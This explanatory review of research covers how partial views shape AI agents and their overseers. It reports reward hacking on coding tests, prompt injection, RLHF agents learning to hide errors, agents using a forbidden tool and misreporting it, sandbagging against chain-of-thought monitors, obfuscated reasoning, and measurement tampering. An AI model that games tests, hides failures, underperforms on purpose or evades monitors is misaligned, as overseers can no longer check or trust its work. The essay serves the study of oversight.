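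The wording of the instructions also affected how often GPT-5 cheated. On a set of shorter programming problems, telling it to stop and report faulty tests cut its cheating from 92% to 1%. On the larger projects, it cheated on contradictory tests 66% of the time under looser instructions and 54% under similarly strict ones. A language-model agent also observes its written goal, so φ and the goal are harder to separate than they are for a robot.

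Feedback has a similar trade-off. When Zhong and colleagues let agents try again after learning which tests had failed, average honest success rose from 80% to 83%, but cheating on contradictory tests rose from 33% to 38%. Less detailed feedback might sometimes be enough. In a small pilot, Park and Choi told an agent only whether they had accepted each change, without the scores. Its results with simulated users were similar, averaging 110.0 compared with 113.0 when it also saw the scores.

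Designers can also use hidden tests to detect cheating afterwards, since code written to pass only the visible tests should fail the hidden ones. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark that makes this kind of cheating easy, hidden tests improved detection only slightly, while a language model judge was highly effective at detecting unambiguous cases.

### Answers that reach the agent by other routes

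Many coding benchmarks use bugs that people have already fixed, so an agent may find the answer without seeing any tests. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports a study by the coding-tool company Cursor. Another model read the records of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known fix, usually from the web and sometimes from the project's version history, instead of working one out.

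Cursor then removed the history and blocked nearly all web access. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Opus's 14-point drop is much smaller than the share of fixes it had looked up, so it could evidently solve many of those bugs without help. Some of the drop may come from losing honest uses of the web, such as reading documentation.

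The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. A channel that is harmless with one model may therefore change what a benchmark measures with the next. Looking up a known fix is sensible in ordinary work, and it becomes a shortcut, like those robot policies learned, only when the designer wants to measure whether the agent can find the fix itself. Models may also act differently when they notice signs of testing, and closing these channels doesn't fully prevent that.

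### Text written by strangers

Anyone can write a web page, an email or a public bug report. A language model receives both instructions and information as text, so a stranger can put an instruction inside something the agent is supposed to treat as information. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. For instance, a bug report could contain a request to send the user's passwords to some address, and an agent that reads it might comply.

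As with tests, blocking a channel removes useful information along with the risk. Suppose reading public comments lets an agent fix five more bugs in every hundred tasks, each worth 1 unit, but in one task in a thousand the comments contain an attack that succeeds and does 100 units of harm. The average gain is 0.05 per task and the average loss is 0.1, so the agent should not read the comments. If the agent had no access to passwords and a successful attack did only 10 units of harm, the average loss would be 0.01 and reading them would be worthwhile. The best choice of φ therefore depends on what the agent can do.

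Designers can restrict a channel without closing it. Cursor's restricted set-up let agents download software packages from an approved list of sites and blocked everything else. It was meant to keep known fixes out, but an approved list also reduces the number of strangers who can reach the agent. A harness can also label each piece of text with its source, which helps if the model has learned to ignore instructions from untrusted sources. A summary could undo this protection by recording a stranger's request as unfinished work and omitting its source.

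### Agents that choose what to look at

Most of the robots in earlier sections received a fixed set of inputs at every step. A software agent can often run a search, open another file or ask the user, so it may need only one more action to get a missing fact. That makes it more like Hu and colleagues' robot arm, which learned to scan its workspace for an object, than like the delivery cart. Its limits depend on everything it could find out with its tools before it has to act, not just on the text it starts with.

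Aliasing still matters when no tool can reveal the difference. If OpenAI's two-space test is hidden from an agent, the agent can search the whole project and still not find out about the second space, unless another file mentions it. Asking the user would help only if the user knew about it.

The robot findings about memory apply well to coding agents, which can use their files as a memory that survives the loss of their history. The findings about shortcuts apply less directly, because the robot policies learned to rely on an input during training, whereas Opus 4.8 searched for known fixes while it was working. To prevent such searches, a designer has to consider everything the agent could reach, which changes as models become more capable.

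Robot researchers often retrained the policy for each set of inputs, but most of the software studies changed the inputs to a model that was already trained. They are therefore closer to experiments that scramble an input than to ones that retrain the policy without it. Removing the history might hurt performance less if the model had been trained to work from summaries.

Some agents can also decide when to shorten their own history. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), this might help because a harness that waits until the history is nearly full leaves the agent working with outdated or mistaken text, while one that summarises at regular intervals may erase something in the middle of a subtask. But an agent can avoid both problems only if it recognises when its history has become a hindrance. *CTXAgent* describes an earlier study in which models didn't recognise this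 without prompting, though the study suggested that stronger models might need less help.

Agents may also need a way to report a problem. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a faulty task for a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The option gave the agents another way to respond to a problem they could already see, without adding any information about the task.

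An agent that doesn't suspect a problem has no reason to ask or search. The agents that stopped early in Chen and colleagues' tests could still use their tools, but their summaries had presented a tentative finding as settled, so they didn't check it.

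## Human feedback based on a partial view

An agent can learn to exploit gaps in the view of the people who judge it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one, and an algorithm trained the hand to do more of what they picked. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball.

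Presumably some of the hand's early movements happened to look like a grasp from the camera's angle, people preferred those clips, and training made the movements more common. This didn't require the hand to have any concept of a camera or an audience. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene. This helped people judge depth without changing the task or their idea of a good grasp.

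*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) collects people's comparisons, finds the reward function that best explains them, and trains the agent on that reward. The reward depends on what the evaluators observed as well as what they want. Developers now use versions of RLHF to train language models.

### Training for how good the behaviour looks

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an agent that perceives the full state and an evaluator who doesn't. Let s be the whole sequence of states in an episode, and let G(s) be its *return*, the total reward the evaluator would give it with full knowledge. The evaluator receives only the observation O(s), where O plays the same role for the evaluator as φ does for the agent.

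The evaluator fills the gaps with beliefs. B(s′ | o) is the probability the evaluator gives to the sequence s′ after observing o. The return that the evaluator expects is therefore

(B·G)(o) = Σ B(s′ | o) G(s′),

where the sum covers all possible sequences. When comparing two episodes, the evaluator usually prefers the one with the higher expected return, and the larger the difference, the more reliable the choice.

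Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the evaluator had observed everything. With unlimited comparisons, and if each sequence of states always produces the same observation, it learns

G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s)),

up to a constant that doesn't affect behaviour. Training then maximises G_obs, which measures how good the behaviour looks. Two episodes that look the same to the evaluator therefore get the same score.

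The evaluator can be wrong in either direction. The *overestimation error* of an episode is E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)), and the *underestimation error* is E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)). Averaging over the episodes that a policy produces gives its true return J, its apparent return J_obs, and its average errors Ē⁺ and Ē⁻. Lang and colleagues use these to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

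- *Deceptive inflation*: the policy has a higher apparent return than the reference and a higher average overestimation error.
- *Overjustification*: the policy has a lower true return than the reference and a lower average underestimation error.

One example of overjustification is a student who spends a whole weekly meeting with a supervisor describing last week's work, when 15 minutes would do. The supervisor ends up better informed, but they have no time left to plan the next steps.

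Their central result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that observations are deterministic. If a policy looks best but isn't, then compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

This follows from the identity J_obs = J + Ē⁺ − Ē⁻, which holds for every policy. If a policy looks better than the best policy but is actually worse, its Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ must be larger. Either its overestimation error Ē⁺ is higher, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimation error Ē⁻ is lower, which is overjustification.

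The theorem classifies failures but doesn't show how often they happen, and it doesn't apply when the policy that looks best really is best. The definition of deceptive inflation doesn't require an intention to deceive, so it covers the simulated hand.

Some of the model's assumptions about people are generous, for example, that they weigh expected returns consistently. The model also assumes that the evaluator's beliefs stay fixed however the agent behaves, which may be too pessimistic, because a real evaluator might learn the agent's habits. Lang and colleagues show that an evaluator who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would judge its average return correctly, even with a partial view.

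### When hiding errors pays

In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. The evaluator reads only a log. Installing the drivers adds 1 to the reward, installing CUDA adds another 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, which keeps a failure out of the log. A hidden failure subtracts an additional r because the evaluator dislikes concealment.

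If a log mentions only the drivers, the agent either stopped after installing them, for a return of 1, or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error, for a return of −4 − r. Let p_H be the probability the evaluator gives to a hidden failure on seeing such a log.

Suppose that r = 1 and CUDA installs successfully half the time. If the agent logs its errors, its average return is (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5. If it hides them, the average is (11 − 5)/2 = 3. But a hidden failure looks worth 1 − 6p_H to the evaluator, so the average return from hiding errors appears to be (11 + 1 − 6p_H)/2 = 6 − 3p_H. This is more than the 3.5 from logging them whenever p_H is below 5/6.

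RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide errors if the evaluator's suspicion is below about 83%, and to log them if it is higher. In general, the switch comes at p_H = 5/(5 + r), so if the evaluator objects more strongly to hidden errors, RLHF trains the agent to log them at a lower level of suspicion. With r = 5, the switch comes at 50%. When Lang and colleagues trained agents with different values of r and p_H, the agents switched where the formula predicted.

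The table adds a case in which CUDA installs successfully only 10% of the time. The last two columns give the apparent return at two levels of suspicion.

| Chance of success | Behaviour after installing the drivers | True return | Apparent, p_H = 50% | Apparent, p_H = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 50% | Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
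| 10% | Stop | 1 | −2 | −4.4 |
| 10% | Try CUDA, log errors | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | Try CUDA, hide errors | −3.4 | −0.7 | −2.9 |

When the chance of success is 50%, a more suspicious evaluator would produce the intended behaviour. A log that always recorded errors would too, because the hiding agent would then get its true score of 3 instead of 4.5. The evaluator's values would stay the same. This supports the idea that choosing a view is part of specifying a task, although here the view is the evaluator's, not the agent's.

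If installing CUDA has a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but it won't learn to do so at any level of evaluator suspicion. Trying CUDA and hiding the errors always looks better to the evaluator than stopping, because it leaves the same log after a failure and sometimes leads to a visible success. An evaluator with 50% suspicion trains the agent to try CUDA and hide the errors. An evaluator with 90% suspicion trains it to try CUDA and log the errors, because the evaluator distrusts the log that stopping would leave. The agent then makes an attempt that will probably fail, only to show that it has nothing to hide, which is called overjustification.

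A second example reverses the problem. The agent installs Python and can then install NumPy, a package for numerical work. By default, a successful NumPy installation adds nothing to the log, so the log looks the same as if the agent had not tried. The agent can also produce a long log that proves the installation worked, but the evaluator would rather not read it. The best behaviour is to install NumPy without the long log.

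Ordinary RLHF never selects this, because stopping leaves the same log as a quiet success and avoids the risk of a visible failure. With a 50% chance of success and a penalty of 1 for the long log, the agent stops if the evaluator gives a quiet success a probability above 30%, and produces the long log if that probability is below 30%.

### What the feedback can't reveal

A designer who knows the evaluator's beliefs can try to correct for them. The algorithm then looks for returns that would explain the evaluator's comparisons given those beliefs, rather than returns that would explain them if the evaluator had observed everything. This uses the feedback properly, but more than one set of returns may still fit the comparisons.

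Theorem 5.2 describes what remains uncertain. Even with unlimited comparisons and perfect knowledge of B, the algorithm can determine the true return function G only up to a constant and any function G′ that satisfies two conditions:

- Some assignment of rewards to states produces G′.
- B·G′ = 0, so G′ averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator observes.

Lang and colleagues call the set of all such functions the *ambiguity*. Adding one of them to G leaves every comparison unchanged, so no learning algorithm can distinguish the result from G using the feedback alone.

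In the CUDA task, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the evaluator considers the two cases equally likely, adding 100 to the value of a success with suppression and subtracting 100 from the value of a success without it would leave the evaluator's feedback unchanged. An agent trained on these altered values would always suppress error messages.

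The NumPy task doesn't have this problem. Only two of its sequences share a log, and the feedback on the others is enough to work out the value of stopping. The feedback also gives the average value of the two sequences under the evaluator's beliefs. Together, these two values determine the value of a quiet success.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction on simulated evaluators whose beliefs they knew exactly. The percentage after each task is the chance of a successful installation.

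| Task | Evaluator's belief about an uninformative log | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that models the belief | Best behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Log errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Stop | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Produce long log | Install quietly | Install quietly |

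Modelling the evaluator's partial view gave the best behaviour in three of the four cases, while ordinary RLHF never did. But Lang and colleagues attribute the success on the CUDA task to luck, because the ambiguity remained. So only the two NumPy cases show the correction working as expected in theory.

Small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided there is no ambiguity. Ambiguity can make the correction harmful. In another example, some return functions that fit the feedback perfectly lead to worse behaviour than maximising how good things look.

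### Beliefs about features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an evaluator's beliefs in terms of *features*, such as whether a piece of code is simple or contains a security flaw, because nobody forms probabilities over every possible history of a computer. The true return is a weighted sum of the features an episode has. The evaluator's rating applies the same weights to the features the evaluator believes the episode has.

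The analysis also extends to evaluators who are shown everything but don't understand all of it. In one example, an evaluator reads four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. The evaluator believes none of the four has a flaw, so the ratings contain no information about how bad flaws are. A reward function that favours flaws would fit the ratings as well as the correct one does.

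Adding a fifth piece of code, with a flaw that the evaluator notices, solves the problem. Suppose valid code is worth 2 and a flaw lowers its value by 10. The evaluator rates the code with the missed flaw at 2 and the code with the noticed flaw at −8. If the designer knows which flaw the evaluator missed, they can calculate the effect of a flaw from the difference between the two ratings and correct the first rating to −8.

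More generally, the feedback determines the true return if the features of every possible episode are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believes are present in the rated examples. The designer can use a model of the evaluator's beliefs without knowing them exactly, as long as it is flexible enough to represent them and free of ambiguity. These two requirements conflict because making a model more flexible never reduces its ambiguity. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from a large pretrained AI model, but their work is theoretical and doesn't test this.

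A practical weakness of the proposal is that a designer who can tell the evaluator has missed a flaw can often just point it out. Modelling the evaluator's beliefs seems most useful when the designer knows what kind of mistake people make but can't correct every instance.

### Evidence from human evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer while able to see the passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests.

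The answering model learned from a reward model that imitated either people's general preferences between chatbot replies or judgements of answers to this kind of question. The programming model earned reward for passing the two simplest available tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators rely on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | After training |
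|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more correct than before. The answering models got better at inventing convincing evidence and arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the three to five tests the evaluators wrote, even when the code was wrong. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they hadn't become careless.

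This looks like deceptive inflation, but a later critique casts doubt on the result. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward models scored the argument for an answer without receiving the passage it was about, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

The answering model was also missing information. The training code cut each passage so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable. A model can't learn to answer such questions correctly, so it can only earn more reward by learning to be persuasive.

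Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and made some other changes. With the general reward, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of staying flat. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. In the original set-up, though, the reward had risen while accuracy fell. That didn't happen in this run, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation for the original result.

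They tested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with people. In the programming task, they found a milder version of the same issue, in which about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. They accept that human feedback can create an incentive to mislead, and dispute only how strongly ordinary training produces it.

The figures from Wen and colleagues are therefore poor evidence about a well-designed training process. But together the two studies are informative about observation design, because with the same kind of reward model, a language model learned to answer correctly when both models received the whole passage and learned little when they didn't.

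### Agents that earn reward for results

The prediction should matter more for agents that use tools, because an evaluator often sees only the final result. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models to answer questions by searching. The models also had a tool that revealed the correct answer, but they were not allowed to use it. The reward depended only on the final answer.

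After training, the agents used the forbidden tool on at least 99.7% of questions, up from fewer than 1% before. The share of questions they answered correctly without it fell from 16–33% to zero.

The trained agents mostly took a shortcut that the reward process couldn't detect, without disguising it. They lied about it on only 5% to 15% of questions, by presenting the forbidden tool's output as an ordinary search result. Even the undisguised shortcut counts as deceptive inflation, because anyone judging the answers alone would overestimate how well the agents had followed their instructions.

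Li and colleagues' own figures for a role-playing task don't support their claim that training for results drove deception to nearly 100% in all their tasks. In the role-playing task, an agent with a hidden mistake or motive had to answer a user's questions about it. After training on a reward model's scores, deception rose from 88% to 93% for one model but fell from 81% to 77% for another and from 69% to 31% for the third. A partial view allows some kinds of deception to be rewarded, but whether training makes them more common depends on the task and the model.

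*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) also found no clear increase in deception. Its agents deceived in 51% of cases before training, and rewarding them for results changed the rate by no more than the margin of error. Adding training examples that favoured honesty reduced the rate to 40%. According to the paper, the lack of an increase may reflect the scale of training and how often the reward applied.

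Li and colleagues also tried adding a *monitor*, a second language model that checks the agent's record and lowers the agent's reward when it finds deception. These are the results for the largest of the three agents on the search task.

| Training | Used forbidden tool | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Reward for results only | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed monitor that gives a verdict | 37.0% | 35.1% |
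| Fixed monitor that cites evidence | 24.8% | 37.6% |
| Monitor trained alongside the agent | 0.0% | 47.4% |
| Smaller monitor trained alongside the agent | 0.0% | 47.8% |

The fixed monitors did worse with the two smaller agents, which still used the forbidden tool on 48% to 100% of questions. The monitor that cites evidence received the full record of the agent's actions, but it also had to recognise which parts mattered and keep doing so as the agent found new ways to get past it.

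A trained monitor could also learn to make things up, because it earns reward for accusations. A separate model therefore checked that each quotation appeared in the record and supported the accusation. When this model did not check quotations, it accepted about half of the false accusations, and the agent went back to using the forbidden tool almost every time.

### Comparing the remedies

The most direct remedy is to show evaluators more, which for the simulated hand took only a few lines on a screen. This works best when the designer knows which fact is missing and can display it easily. It helps less when evaluators are short of time, as in Wen and colleagues' study, where they had the whole passage but only three minutes to use it. A longer log also takes more effort to read, as in the NumPy example.

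A display also can't show what hasn't happened yet. *RLHS* (2025) treats this as a separate problem from partial observability. An evaluator may know everything about a conversation with an AI system and still misjudge how the system's advice will turn out. The paper proposes simulating the consequences so that the feedback can take them into account.

Modelling people's beliefs is attractive when the missing facts are hard to check, because it doesn't require showing people anything new. But it can't remove the ambiguity, and it needs a good account of beliefs that differ from person to person. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) uses a measure of "belief misalignment" to study deception in dialogue. Li and colleagues object that such methods need facts or beliefs that the designer can measure for each task, which are rarely available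 in open-ended work.

Designers can also combine many easy partial checks with a few full ones that take more work. Lang and colleagues suggest this but don't test it. The CUDA example gives a rough idea of what share of the checks might need to be full. If the chance of success is 50%, suspicion is 50% and the agent can't predict which episodes the evaluator will check in full, hiding errors looks worth 4.5 in a partial check and 3 in a full one. The average falls below the 3.5 for logging errors only if more than two thirds of the checks are full.

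A large penalty makes rare checks more effective. If the evaluator fully checks one episode in ten, an extra penalty of more than 17 for each hidden failure it finds makes it better for the agent to log errors.

Full checks can also correct the evaluator's beliefs. An agent that always tries CUDA and hides its errors leaves an uninformative log only when it fails. An evaluator who learned this from a few full checks would treat every such log as a hidden failure, and would then correctly value hiding errors at 3. But the evaluator would have to update these beliefs whenever the agent changed. Otherwise, if a later agent sensibly stopped after installing the drivers, the evaluator would mistake its log for a hidden failure.

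The remaining remedy is to let evaluators question the agent, which may already have the information they lack. If it answered truthfully, a few well-chosen questions could give them a nearly full view. But training an agent on the evaluators' approval rewards answers that look good, just as it rewards logs that look good, so this remedy requires a way to elicit what the model actually knows.

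## What an overseer needs to see to check an agent

Evaluators can check a requirement only if compliance and violation look different to them, whether they question the agent or read its logs. If both leave the same record, studying the record more carefully won't help. For example, if the delivery cart stops for one obstacle in ten, evaluators can't tell from a log of its distances and stops whether it is stopping for the people.

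The condition π = g∘φ limits an overseer's verdicts in the same way that it limits an agent's actions. If acceptable and unacceptable behaviour look the same to an overseer, the overseer has to approve some violations or reject some good work, however sound its standards are.

### Judges that read only part of the work

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) develops this idea into a theory of evaluation. It represents each judge by a *partition*, which sorts all possible cases into groups whose members the judge can't tell apart. The judge bases its verdict on what it perceives, so it gives every case in a group the same verdict.

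In Mahran's example, a worked solution has either valid or flawed reasoning and a final answer that is a digit from 0 to 9, which makes 20 possible solutions. A judge who reads only final answers can distinguish 10 groups, each containing a valid and a flawed solution with the same answer. A longer marking guide does not increase that number if it covers only the final answer.

A second judge who also reads only final answers adds nothing. An observer who reads only the reasoning can sort the 20 solutions into just two groups, but the observer and the first judge together can tell all 20 apart. In general, an extra monitor helps only if it can distinguish at least two cases that none of the existing monitors can. An overseer worried about flawed reasoning would therefore gain more from adding a less capable model that reads the reasoning than a highly capable one that reads only the answers.

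The theory assumes that a judge either can or can't tell two cases apart, and that the same input always produces the same response. It leaves out noisy perception and any memory that carries over from one test to the next. Noise matters because weak evidence can add up. Suppose the judge is wrong about the reasoning 10% of the time. The judge can't be certain about any single solution, but out of 100 solutions would mark about 10 as flawed if all were valid, and about 50 if half were flawed.

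### Why a failed test doesn't prove inability

Mahran also asks what a judge can learn about a model's abilities. In one test, the judge sends the model a solution, and the model passes if the judge can't tell its reply from the original. A model that understands the reasoning and one that ignores it could both reply every time with a valid solution that has the same final answer. Both models pass all 20 cases, and the judge who reads only final answers can't tell them apart.

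Adding the observer helps if the model cooperates. A model that understands the reasoning can now pass all 20 cases, while one that ignores it must fail some. But a model hiding its understanding can keep sending valid solutions and fail on every flawed one, just as a model without the ability would. Better judges can therefore prove that a model has an ability, but they can't prove from behaviour alone that it lacks one. A company that argues its model is safe because it failed a test of some dangerous skill is assuming that the model didn't hide the skill.

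To be sure of exposing a real weakness, the judge must also test every relevant pair of cases, which is rarely feasible. A model that answers at random may also pass by luck. If it can't distinguish the two cases in a pair, its chance of passing both is at most one in four, or at most one in 64 if the judge tests each case three times.

Evaluators can sometimes learn more by changing the model. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice and colleagues (2025) added random noise to models' weights. According to Mahran's account, models told to underperform scored significantly higher with noise in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. The noise presumably disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the models' skill.

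### Records that the agent can't write

An overseer usually has several sources of information about an agent, such as its answer, its written reasoning and a system log. Mahran proves that if the overseer checks the sources against each other, an agent that controls one source and can't influence the others can hide only what all the others miss.

Suppose a coding agent reports that it ran the tests and they passed. If the sandbox independently logs every command but not the results, an overseer can tell from the log whether the agent ran the tests but not whether they passed, so the agent could see them fail and still report a pass.

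Real agents are worse at concealment than the theory allows. Chloe Li, Phuong and Siegel (2025), in *LLMs Can Covertly Sandbag on Capability Evaluations Against Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, prompted models to underperform while a monitor read their reasoning and answers. The models wrote everything the monitor read, so in principle they could have fooled it every time. Among the attempts that did lower the score, the monitor approved 2–6% when the models weren't told about it and 16–36% when they were.

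### Requirements that a finite record can't settle

Some requirements are hard to check even with a perfect log. In *PSL Model Checking and Run-Time Verification via Testers*, Pnueli and Zaks (2006) studied programs that check a system while it runs. They call a requirement *monitorable* after a given record if some finite series of further events would settle whether the requirement is met, whatever happens afterward.

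The rule "the agent never deletes a file outside its project" is monitorable because a single such deletion proves a violation. No finite record can prove compliance, since the agent might still delete such a file later. The rule "the agent eventually answers every request" is not monitorable because no finite record can prove either violation or compliance. A late answer may still arrive, and a new request may always follow. Adding a one-hour deadline makes the rule monitorable, since a request left unanswered for an hour is then a violation.

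The definition concerns time and assumes that the monitor perceives the relevant events. A monitor can't check the first requirement from a log that omits file deletions, however long the log runs. The verdict may also come too late to be useful. If a deletion is irreversible, the designer may prefer a stricter rule, such as requiring approval before any deletion, so that the monitor can detect a violation before the file is gone.

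### When training changes what the reasoning reveals

Many language models write out a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer or act. Reading it can help an overseer distinguish between cases where the actions look the same. For example, an agent that edits a test might be fixing a mistake or cheating, and its reasoning may show which.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a monitor with access to a coding agent's reasoning can be far more effective than one that sees only its actions and outputs. The monitor could even be a weaker model than the agent. According to OpenAI's summary, the monitor was very successful at flagging attempts to subvert tests, and the agent had discovered two tricks that worked in nearly all of its training environments.

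Developers who penalise a model for writing about such tricks may train it to hide them, which is a case of deceptive inflation. Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1, while an honest attempt earns 0.4 on average because it often fails. If a grader subtracts 0.8 whenever the reasoning mentions the shortcut, taking it openly earns 0.2, less than an honest attempt. Taking it silently still earns 1, so training favours the silent shortcut.

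Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, shortcut-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

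If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have seen a large improvement while its behaviour got worse. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is fairly strong evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline in mentions. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so its reasoning had become less reliable but was still of some use.

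Showing a grader the reasoning doesn't always have a measurable effect. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company accidentally showed graders the reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company found no clear loss of monitorability, meaning how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour from the reasoning. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, Anthropic made a similar mistake in 8% of the training episodes for several models.

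Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis but describes a kind of damage that the tests could have missed. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes. Suppose the model mentioned a harmful goal in one in a thousand of those episodes, and the grader penalised it each time. That would affect only 15 episodes in a million, but the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal, and a general monitorability score wouldn't change. Redwood estimates about a 3% chance that training suppressed concerning statements of this sort.

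Nobody yet knows how much training pressure it takes to make a model's reasoning less reliable as evidence. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, and this method might eventually help answer the question.

### Uninformative reasoning without a penalty

A flawed reward can have a similar effect even if it doesn't score the reasoning. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three language models on three tasks, once with a correct reward and once with a flawed one, both based only on the output. A monitor then read the task and the reasoning, but not the output, and judged whether the model was pursuing the stated goal.

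In the table, a "hack" is an output that satisfies the flawed reward but violates the instructions. The monitor's score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the monitor flags the hacks and doesn't flag other runs. The ranges cover the three models.

| Task | What the flawed reward paid for | Hacks, flawed reward | Hacks, correct reward | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep to a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0% | 0.08–0.31 |
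| Rate two equally good replies | Preferring Gemini's to Claude's | 93–100% | 0% | 0.01–0.04 |
| Write correct code | Passing some tests but not all | 59–67% | 11–15% | 0.00–0.27 |

On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the hacks. On the first task, a model could write three times the word limit while reasoning mainly about staying within it. Yan and Hewitt suggest that models mostly reason about their instructions, even as training changes what they produce.

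These failures also depended on what the monitor could see. A simple word count of the outputs would have caught every hack on the first task, and comparing many ratings would have exposed the preference for Gemini. The coding result is more worrying, because a developer who trained with an incomplete set of tests may have no better tests for checking the outputs.

As a remedy, the researchers first collect outputs that earned high and low rewards during training. A language model proposes descriptions of what the reward favours, and the researchers keep the one that most improves an untrained model's score. They then include that description in the prompts during training, which teaches the model to discuss the reward openly. One model wrote, "We need to produce buggy solution". The method raised monitorability by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. However,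 a developer with an accurate description of the flaw could often correct the reward instead, so the method seems most useful when that correction is expensive.

Training can also make reasoning more informative. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found that the gains in monitorability seen early in training on tasks with checkable answers depend strongly on the training data. Developers therefore need to measure monitorability again as training proceeds. Guan, Wang and colleagues propose a set of tests for this in *Monitoring Monitorability*.

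### Tampered measurements

An agent can also change what physical sensors report. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while its owners watch through a camera. The system could keep thieves out, or it could put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera and let thieves take the real one. If the owners reward it for a reassuring image, both plans earn the same reward.

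More sensors help as long as the system can't tamper with all of them. A scale under the diamond would show that the diamond was gone even if the camera was seeing a picture of it, unless the system also put a stone of equal weight on the scale. The simulated hand that only appeared to grasp a ball was a simple version of this problem.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the problem into a test for language models. Each case in its four text datasets comes with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. The measurements are reliable on a trusted set of easier cases. On the other cases, positive measurements may mean that the outcome occurred or that something tampered with the measurements, and a detector has to work out which. The researchers' methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but still made avoidable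 errors.

### Asking a model what it knows

The system that guards the vault may represent whether the diamond is there, because it has to predict what its actions will do. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training a *reporter*, a part of the system that answers people's questions. People can reward its answers only when they think they know the truth.

Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One reports what the system knows, while the other predicts what a person would conclude from the camera and reports that. Their reports match whenever the person is right, so the feedback doesn't distinguish them, but only the first would reveal the picture in front of the camera. Adding cases in which people later discovered a trick would help, but a reporter could also fit those by imitating a better-informed person.

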